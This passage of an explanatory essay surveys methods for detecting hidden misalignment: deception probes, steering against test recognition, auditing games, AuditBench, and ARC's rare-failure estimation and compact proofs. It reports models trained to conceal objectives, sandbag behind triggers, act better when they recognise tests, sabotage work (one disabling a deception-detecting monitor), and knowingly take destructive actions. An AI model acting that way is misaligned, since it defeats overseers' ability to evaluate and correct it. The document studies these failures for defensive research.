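If a probe has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and it flags 12% of contexts, the estimated share of bad contexts is 2.5%. This calculation requires an accurate false positive rate. If the rate in deployment is really 11%, the true share is about 1.3%, roughly half the estimate. For failures that occur once in 100,000 runs, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate would be far larger than the failure rate itself.

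Srivastava, whose theorems on testing from outputs alone gave such discouraging bounds, proves a more hopeful one for evaluators with a probe. He calls the difference t − f the probe's quality, γ. To estimate deployment risk to within an error e, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it suffices to collect

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 e^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many again from the test distribution. For γ = 0.8, e = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the first factor is 281,250 and the logarithm is 5.48, which gives about 1.5 million samples of each kind. The rarity of the trigger in testing, which ruined the estimates based on outputs, does not appear in the formula.

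The quality γ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so Cooney's results show which values of γ are realistic. A γ of 0.8 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the best probe achieved on instructed lies in one of the strongest models tested. The follow-up probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained organisms gives a γ of 0.3, which raises the requirement to 11 million. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 raises it to over 600 million.

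These numbers are rough because the printed proof contains an algebraic error in the step meant to correct the estimated harm in trigger contexts for the probe's mistakes. If triggers make up 10% of the samples, the probe is right 90% of the time, and other contexts are harmless, the formula recovers only 56% of the true harm. Estimating how common triggers are does not depend on this step, and that alone requires about 337,000 deployment samples.

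What each evaluator may see matters more for the need to cover deployment. Srivastava's definition lets the evaluator with the probe draw samples from the deployment distribution, which his other evaluators cannot access. This access would help a lot even without a probe, because an evaluator who could observe the harm in each deployment sample could reach the same precision by averaging over only about 18,400 samples. The probe becomes valuable when the harm is not visible in the outputs, as with a well-hidden security hole.

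Using a substitute for the deployment distribution adds an error of up to τL, where L is again the difference in harm between trigger contexts and the rest, and τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of contexts. To keep that error small, the evaluator needs to know that her substitute resembles deployment, which she can't learn from the model's internals.

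### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Researchers can change activations as well as read them. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and watch how the behaviour changes. To study evaluation awareness, they first find a direction **v** that separates texts that look like tests from texts that look like real use, in the same way as they would build a probe. They then run the model on a safety test with

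$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - c\,\mathbf{v},$$

where c sets the strength. If the model misbehaves more often than it did without the change, its recognition of the test was probably part of the reason for its good behaviour.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that suppressing some of the internal representations linked to recognising tests made misaligned behaviour more frequent in some of the company's evaluations. The ordinary results of those evaluations had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was.

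An unchanged result is harder to interpret. The model may behave well whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or **v** may have captured only one of several ways the model represents a test. A change can also mislead, because pushing activations far from their usual values can make any model erratic. Researchers can check for this by testing whether steering with random vectors of the same size disrupts the model's behaviour as much. Steering might also shift behaviour in either direction, since Hsu and Arnesen found that behaviour may depend on what the model guesses a test is for.

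Steering deals with one cause of the mismatch between tests and deployment. If it works, the model responds to a test scenario as it would in real use, but testers still have to think of the scenario.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

A probe answers one question, which its builders must choose in advance. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a more open-ended method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to mention them. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the causal effect of each activation on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output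 of a function changes when each input changes slightly.)

The concepts that the lens finds make up what the researchers call the J-space. They include intermediate steps of reasoning that the model never writes down. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

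For safety work, the lens has the advantage of not needing labelled examples of lies. If a model silently plans to deceive someone, the plan might show up as readable concepts, and the shortcuts that misled the deception probes would not arise in the same form. But Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. A harmful habit that requires no deliberation might therefore leave no trace there. The lens could also be less accurate in an unusual context, because it relies on an average over many contexts.

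Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Readers might conclude that Claude is conscious because the researchers took the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness.

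## Audits for hidden goals and behaviours

Probes are one tool for an alignment audit, a broader investigation into whether a model has goals or habits its developer didn't intend. The auditor, who may be a person, a team or another AI model, usually doesn't know whether there is a problem or what it is. Depending on their access, auditors can talk to the model, read its activations, retrain it or search its training data.

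Researchers test how well audits work through experiments called auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and a second team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, has a limited time to find it.

The share of flawed models that the auditors catch estimates q₁, the probability that a search succeeds if the model is unsafe. The estimate holds for flaws like the planted ones and for auditors with similar skill, tools and time. A developer cannot infer from it whether auditors would find a flaw that arose in ordinary training. To judge how strongly a clean audit suggests that a model is safe, the developer also needs q₀, the rate at which auditors report flaws in models that have none. An auditing game can measure q₀ only if it includes models without flaws.

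### Games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not.

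This suggests that deeper access helps, though the comparison group was a single team. The successful teams' methods included attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that researchers can label with concepts. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show that they needed to read the internals. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer.

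The UK AI Security Institute made the task harder by including models that did not sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors received five models and had to say which of them sandbagged, and on which tests. The two that did were versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which an opposing team had trained to imitate a weaker one with 8 billion. One, code-named Cedar, sandbagged on most tasks unless a string of unused tokens came first. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool description had the usual four-space indentation instead of two. The opposing team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false accusations.

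In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models and concluded that, of the five, only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of the models they accused was a copy of their trusted 8-billion-parameter reference model, padded with layers that do nothing. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, because they could win only by giving confident answers.

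The probes did better than the auditors' verdict. They gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tasks, and a later analysis found the same when it compared only answers that were equally right or wrong. But the auditors could not validate the probes well enough to trust them, and relied mostly on prompting. Their caution was reasonable, because double negatives triggered the probes on a benign model, and the probes scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't.

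In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a test sharply raised its score on that test, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one innocent model but wrongly cleared Oak, and ended with two correct verdicts out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

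Training therefore helped the auditors more than reading activations did. It restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, by 10 points in one case, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Removal may be enough for a developer who only wants to measure what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag in practice might resist such training more than their artificial ones did, and that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

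### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the auditing game more than 11,000 times. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. According to their summary of the work, the more effective method reduced the confession rate of models trained on documents from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

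The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Needs access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | no | 58.0% |
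| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | no | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | no | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | no | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester, using its standard scenarios | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

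Five tools required access to the model's internals. On models with the weaker protection against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models were trained on documents, but made almost no difference if they were trained on conversations. On models with the stronger protection, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Internals did help the agent find some flaws. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two of the text-only tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

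Some tools revealed useful evidence by themselves but didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used a tool. For example, it never tried raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other times the output was misleading. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent also sometimes misinterpreted useful evidence. When one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might do better, so part of this gap may be temporary.

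AuditBench includes no models without a flaw, so it can't be used to estimate q₀. It measures how often an auditor, given ten guesses, can name a flaw that is known to be present. Suppose, generously, that an auditor matched the best tool's success rate of 58% and never reported a flaw in a model that had none. If this auditor found nothing, the odds that the model had a flaw would fall by a factor of 2.4. On the hardest group of models, where success averaged 22.2% across tools, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.3.

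### How Anthropic audits the models it releases

Developers' own audits still depend heavily on observing behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent developed for the company's assessment of Claude 4 held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind test of a lightweight version of Anthropic's release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and added two innocent versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly without looking at their internals.

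Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always noted the sabotage, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts that showed milder, erratic misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores.

Catching three saboteurs out of three puts the 95% lower limit on q₁ at about 0.37, and making no false accusations in two chances puts the upper limit on q₀ at about 0.78. From the counts alone, a clean audit might be uninformative. The transcripts are more convincing. In one, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor changed it so it could no longer detect deception. But nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage from auditors. Treutlein and colleagues say they still need to test subtler saboteurs, models that conceal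 their aims, and models that behave well because they recognise the audit.

Anthropic uses model internals mainly to interpret behaviour and to check whether it can trust the behavioural tests. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed exploratory interpretability and exercises with model organisms as support for the claim that the model couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment. It listed the separate claim that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals under that assessment's findings.

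*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April, describes signs in the activations that the model suspected a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. It also reports that internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The audit found no coherent misaligned goals, but according to the summary, non-negligible risks remained. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

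Finding that a model represented its action as a violation makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it doesn't show that the model acted *because* the action was forbidden, or that it had a further goal. A model that recognises a rule and breaks it to finish a task would presumably represent the violation too.

Anthropic's published conclusions also stop short of saying that its models have no hidden goals. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in the model, not all future alignment risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the model shows no new concerning alignment properties, which is a comparison with earlier models. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment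 from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything an audit had found inside a model.

Outside readers have questioned how much confidence these audits justify. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that the company's AI evaluators are mostly from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down.

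### Finding a flaw without its trigger

If auditors only watch behaviour, they have to find a context in which the model misbehaves. Examining the model's internals might let them detect a hidden goal without finding such a context, because a goal that affects behaviour only in rare contexts could still leave a trace in the internals in ordinary ones. This works only if the trace exists, the auditor's tools can reveal it, and the auditor recognises what it means.

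AuditBench provides some evidence that traces exist. The features about AI regulation appeared while the model was answering 50 generic questions, before the agent had discussed any law with it. Traces can also appear in the text a model writes. The model that praised Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that use internals helped the agent identify the problem. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Similarly, one of Treutlein's saboteurs completed the phrase "The next time I'm deployed," with a plan to plant vulnerabilities and backdoors.

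Oak is evidence against relying on such traces. Its sandbagging was narrow, the probes missed it, and training it on other tasks did not restore its hacking ability. Cedar sandbagged broadly and was easier to detect by both methods. The artificial flaws may also leave unusually clear traces, because researchers instilled them with narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse. Whatever produces the bad behaviour must be in the weights, but it may be inactive in ordinary contexts.

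Tools can miss a trace of a hidden goal. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of features, so it may have no good label for an unusual goal. It may also show so many features that the important one doesn't stand out. When Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar after the game, they found that a feature about giving incorrect information was more active during tests than in ordinary chat, but it was not among the most active features, which an auditor would have looked at first. The original Llama model, which had no planted flaw, had a prominent feature about refusing unethical requests, which could have led the auditors to conclude wrongly that it had one.

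In these experiments, auditors also sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to recognise its significance. The AuditBench agent found features about programming competitions but didn't connect them to cheating, the human auditors doubted correct probe results about Cedar, and Petri's overall reports left out sabotage that its summaries had recorded.

An audit finds a hidden goal only if all three premises hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the goal leaves a trace, an 80% chance that the tools show an existing trace, and an 80% chance that the auditor recognises a visible one. The audit then has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of finding the goal, and a clean result at best roughly halves the odds that the model has one. Better tools and auditors could raise the chance of detection to at most 80%, because they can't find a trace that doesn't exist. Auditing games measure the combined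 probability for planted flaws, but no experiment has measured how often naturally arising goals leave a trace in ordinary contexts.

### Whether evidence from internals persuades anyone

Even a correct finding may not change what a company does. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from internals alone probably won't convince enough people to take strong action, such as withdrawing a model. He imagines a tool that reads a model's knowledge and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. He doubts that people will act on the report if they still can't understand how the harm would come about after an explanation, however well researchers have validated the tool. He expects the same of a deception probe that fires more often when the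 model gets a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks persuasive evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

Greenblatt still sees uses for internals. Researchers could use them to find an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, as long as they don't search so hard that they would find one for any model. Internals could help show whether an observed act of sabotage was deliberate, which is close to how Anthropic used them for Mythos 5. A developer who privately believes the evidence can strengthen her safeguards or use the detector to test remedies. A company could also commit in advance to act on a particular reading, so that nobody would have to persuade it to act when the reading came.

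Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a nearly opposite view in 2025. He wrote that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them. He thought that researchers would need to see inside the models much more clearly. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay suggested reconciling the two views by using what interpretability reveals to construct a behavioural demonstration. If a good probe fired, researchers could investigate further and either find evidence that others would understand or learn that it was a false alarm. This seems right for flaws that researchers can trigger once they know about them, but it doesn't help with harm too subtle for people to understand, which is one of Greenblatt's concerns.

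Another commenter compared deception probes to EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat patients who have no symptoms based on an EEG, because past cases have linked certain patterns to illness. People might similarly trust a deception probe if it reliably predicted visible misbehaviour in weaker models. The commenter conceded that this would work only if the people in charge really wanted to detect misalignment. The link between probe readings and misbehaviour would also have to hold in more capable models, and the probe results on trained lies are a reason to doubt that.

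A third objection was that Greenblatt relied on intuition about what people find convincing. The commenter suggested looking at how societies came to act on earlier dangers, such as tobacco and ozone-depleting chemicals, and thought that much stronger evidence than internals could provide had so far had little effect on the public debate about AI. Anthropic's change of risk rating in September 2026 fits Greenblatt's view, since it followed incidents that outsiders could understand. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show that the company would have ignored strong evidence from model internals.

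Greenblatt's argument applies less well to evidence of safety. If a model's internals suggest that it is safe, a developer cannot confirm this with a single transcript, because no transcript can rule out a hidden goal. At best, she can show that the method used to read the internals caught flawed models and cleared sound ones in blind tests, which again means measuring q₁ and q₀.

A company that acts on evidence of misalignment may lose a valuable product, so its staff have a motive to doubt that evidence and to accept evidence that the model is safe. Reassuring results therefore need more scrutiny, even though staff will probably resist them less. A developer doesn't need proof of scheming to reject a safety case. If she can't rule out a hidden goal, she can add safeguards without persuading anyone that the goal exists.

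### How reliable interpretability could become

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against deception by superhuman systems. Current tools leave part of a network's computation unexplained, and researchers can't be sure that this part is unimportant. If they find no deceptive reasoning, the model may still represent it in a form their tools miss. Nanda would use interpretability as one of several defences, since its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests.

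The blind experiments largely support him. Auditors sometimes found things in a model's internals that they had missed in conversation, but no tool that used internals worked across all the models, and some made the auditors less accurate. These results concern today's tools, whereas supporters of ambitious interpretability want a full account of how a network produces its behaviour. Such an account would solve the problem of the missing trace, because it would include mechanisms that are inactive in ordinary contexts.

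The evidence that anyone can produce one comes from very small systems. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This let them isolate the parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, and check that those parts were enough to do the task. They found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas the Llama model in AuditBench has 70 billion weights.

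## Estimates and proofs computed from a model's weights

With a full account of how a network produces its behaviour, a developer could calculate how often the network fails, or prove that it never does, instead of only searching for suspicious features. Researchers can already do such calculations and proofs for very small networks, and a one-neuron network is enough to show what the calculation requires.

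Suppose the neuron's input z follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The neuron outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and any output above 5 counts as a failure. A tester who draws inputs at random needs about 3.5 million draws for each failure she can expect to see. Someone who knows the neuron's formula needs no draws, because the output exceeds 5 exactly when the input does:

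$$\Pr(z>5)\approx 2.9\times 10^{-7}.$$

This figure holds only for that input distribution. If the inputs in real use have a mean of 2 instead of 0, the failure probability is about 0.00135, which is about 4,700 times as high, although the neuron is the same. A developer who can guarantee that the input never exceeds 4 has proved that the output can't exceed 4 either. This worst-case claim doesn't depend on an input distribution, but the developer still has to state the set of allowed inputs and enforce it.

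### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the same problem for language models. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that wants to replace sampling with calculation. Low probability estimation, as they define it, is the task of estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

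when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. D is an input distribution that someone has specified formally, M is the model, and C is a rule that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour in question. A tester who relies on sampling can't tell a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution,

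$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right].$$

For the single neuron, q could be a bell curve centred on 5. Half the draws then fail, and each failure is given a weight of at most 4 in a million. A thousand draws give the failure probability to within about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same accuracy.

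A good q is harder to find for a language model. Wu and Hilton use the weights to calculate which input tokens would push the model towards the target output, and make those tokens more likely. One of their two methods chooses each token independently. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both methods have to find real failures, so they are a form of red-teaming, followed by a correction for the changed sampling probabilities.

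The other family, activation extrapolation, can produce an estimate without finding a failure. The researchers run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or output scores, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the failure region. In the better of their two versions, they split the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treat these as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. 65,000 runs could give over four billion artificial combinations, some of which may fail even if none of the runs did. The method of Jones and colleagues also extrapolates from ordinary runs, but it uses the probabilities of bad outputs rather than activations.

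Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently. The behaviour was always the model making one particular token its top choice for the next token. For each distribution they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by brute force with 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

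Both kinds of importance sampling beat the better form of activation extrapolation, which beat ordinary sampling. The simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The scoring rule penalized an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high, which is suitable because underestimates give false reassurance.

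The experiment makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because the researchers adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A developer who cannot measure the true probabilities would have nothing to fit the formula to. The behaviour was also artificial, since a developer worried about a single token could block it. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still, but the team didn't try them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

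Some failures are practically impossible to find. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen string. If a model computed SHA-256 and failed only when the output was one particular string, importance sampling would therefore return zero. But anyone who knows what the function does can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of failure at 1 in 2^256.

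### How wide the input distribution has to be

Wu and Hilton hope to use such estimates against a model that behaves well only until deployment. A developer would not have to predict which contexts are common in deployment. She would choose an input distribution wide enough to give every context that might arise there some probability, however small, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.

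Covering a wider range of inputs requires a more precise estimate. As with test suites, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the estimated rate if no context is more than K times as frequent in deployment as under the estimate's distribution. Suppose that distribution consists of random strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that each string has a probability of 10^-50. If one of them makes up a thousandth of real use, K is at least 10^47. Showing from this bound that the model fails less than once in a million uses would require a failure rate on random strings below 10^-53.

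No one could check an estimate that small by sampling. Wu and Hilton's brute-force measurements went down to probabilities of about one in a billion, where they were based on only about four occurrences. A developer would therefore have to trust the theory behind the estimate. Wu and Hilton note that she would also need a very strict definition of catastrophe, because a harmless model might accidentally meet a looser one on some strange input.

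### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is to estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can, by understanding the network's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to find an example. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate each probability, and multiplying the probabilities gives 10^-18.

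ARC does not expect people to understand the structure. It wants an explanation in a formal language, which may be as long and as unreadable as the network itself, and an algorithm that turns the explanation into an estimate. The conjecture that this is always possible is called the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network architecture M has an estimation algorithm G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π of about the same length as θ or shorter, with three properties for any error tolerance ε:

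- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- On average, G's squared error is no larger than sampling's with that many inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

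The input has two parts, c and x. G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, because the explanation could just contain the answer if there were only one average to estimate.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network outputs 0 on average, and the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an average of about 1, because it assumes that the tested inputs are representative. A mechanistic algorithm doesn't make that assumption, and needs a structural reason for whatever its estimate implies about untested inputs. Nothing in its explanation connects the hundred inputs to the rest, so its estimate must be 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs.

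An algorithm that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures. ARC hopes that an algorithm that does as well as sampling on every network, including those with no useful structure, will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The principle also has to include a way to find the explanation. In ARC's "train and explain" version, a second algorithm runs during training and builds the explanation as the weights change, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation needed for training.

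The principle is a bold conjecture. It implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

### What ARC can do with random networks

In May 2026 ARC published a result for the simplest case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks that alternate between multiplying values by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each value, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it.

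The algorithm summarises the whole distribution with numbers called cumulants and calculates how they change from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The algorithm can calculate exactly how a matrix multiplication changes the cumulants. For the activation function, it uses a series approximation and drops the cumulants above a chosen order.

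In an invented example, two neurons each receive an independent standard normal input and replace negative values with zero, so each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A third neuron adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and also replaces negative values with zero. Before that last step, its value has a mean of −0.202 and a variance of 0.682. Treating this value as normally distributed gives an average final output of 0.238, but the true average is 0.256. The error comes from the skew in the sum of the two outputs, which tracking third-order cumulants would take into account. In a wide layer, each value is a sum of many terms, so it is usually closer to a normal distribution and the dropped cumulants matter less.

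Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for networks of a fixed depth, its best algorithm can reach a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof assumes that the function applied to each value is a polynomial. The experiments instead used a function that replaces negative values with zero, in networks 256 neurons wide. The best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, according to the paper, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

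The test on rare events is more relevant to safety. The team defined an event as an output above 3 from a network with four hidden layers, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling with that much computation would almost always have found no such event. The algorithm beat every alternative the team tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times too small for sampling to detect.

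These figures are averages over random networks, but a developer needs an estimate for one trained network. Training selects weights because they do something unusual, and this may make some of the dropped cumulants important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. Wu and colleagues also list networks chosen by an adversary, very deep networks and narrow networks as open problems.

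Wu and Hilton also list as an open problem how to handle input distributions that are known only through samples. Deployment traffic is an example, since a developer has logs of past conversations but no formula that generates future ones. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution. A developer could train one on her logs and estimate how often her own model fails on the contexts the generative model produces. Even a perfect estimate would apply to deployment only if those contexts resembled the real ones.

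### Proofs about small transformers

An estimate can be wrong, so for the most serious harms a developer might prefer formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Most work on verifying neural networks has proved local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the output. A developer also needs to know what the network does on very different inputs.

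*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees about the accuracy of 151 tiny single-layer transformers over all possible inputs. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, they are right on 99.92% of inputs. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so the researchers could get the exact accuracy by running them all. To find proofs shorter than this exhaustive check, they first worked out how the networks do the task. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

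This understanding lets a proof skip most inputs. For example, one proof shows that if a network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on all sequences related to them. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst-case error.

| Proof strategy | How the cost grows | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
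|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v^(k+1)·k·d | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | v³·k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify parts of the network | v²·k² + v²·d | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining errors | v²·k² + v²·d | 2 million | 34.9% |

Here v is the number of possible tokens, k the length of the input and d the width of the network. By these formulas, increasing the input from four numbers to eight would multiply the computation needed for the exhaustive proof by about 34 million, but for the second proof by only four. But the second proof guarantees only 95.3% accuracy for a network that is almost always right. That guarantee allows up to 47,000 errors in a million inputs, so it could not rule out a rare catastrophe.

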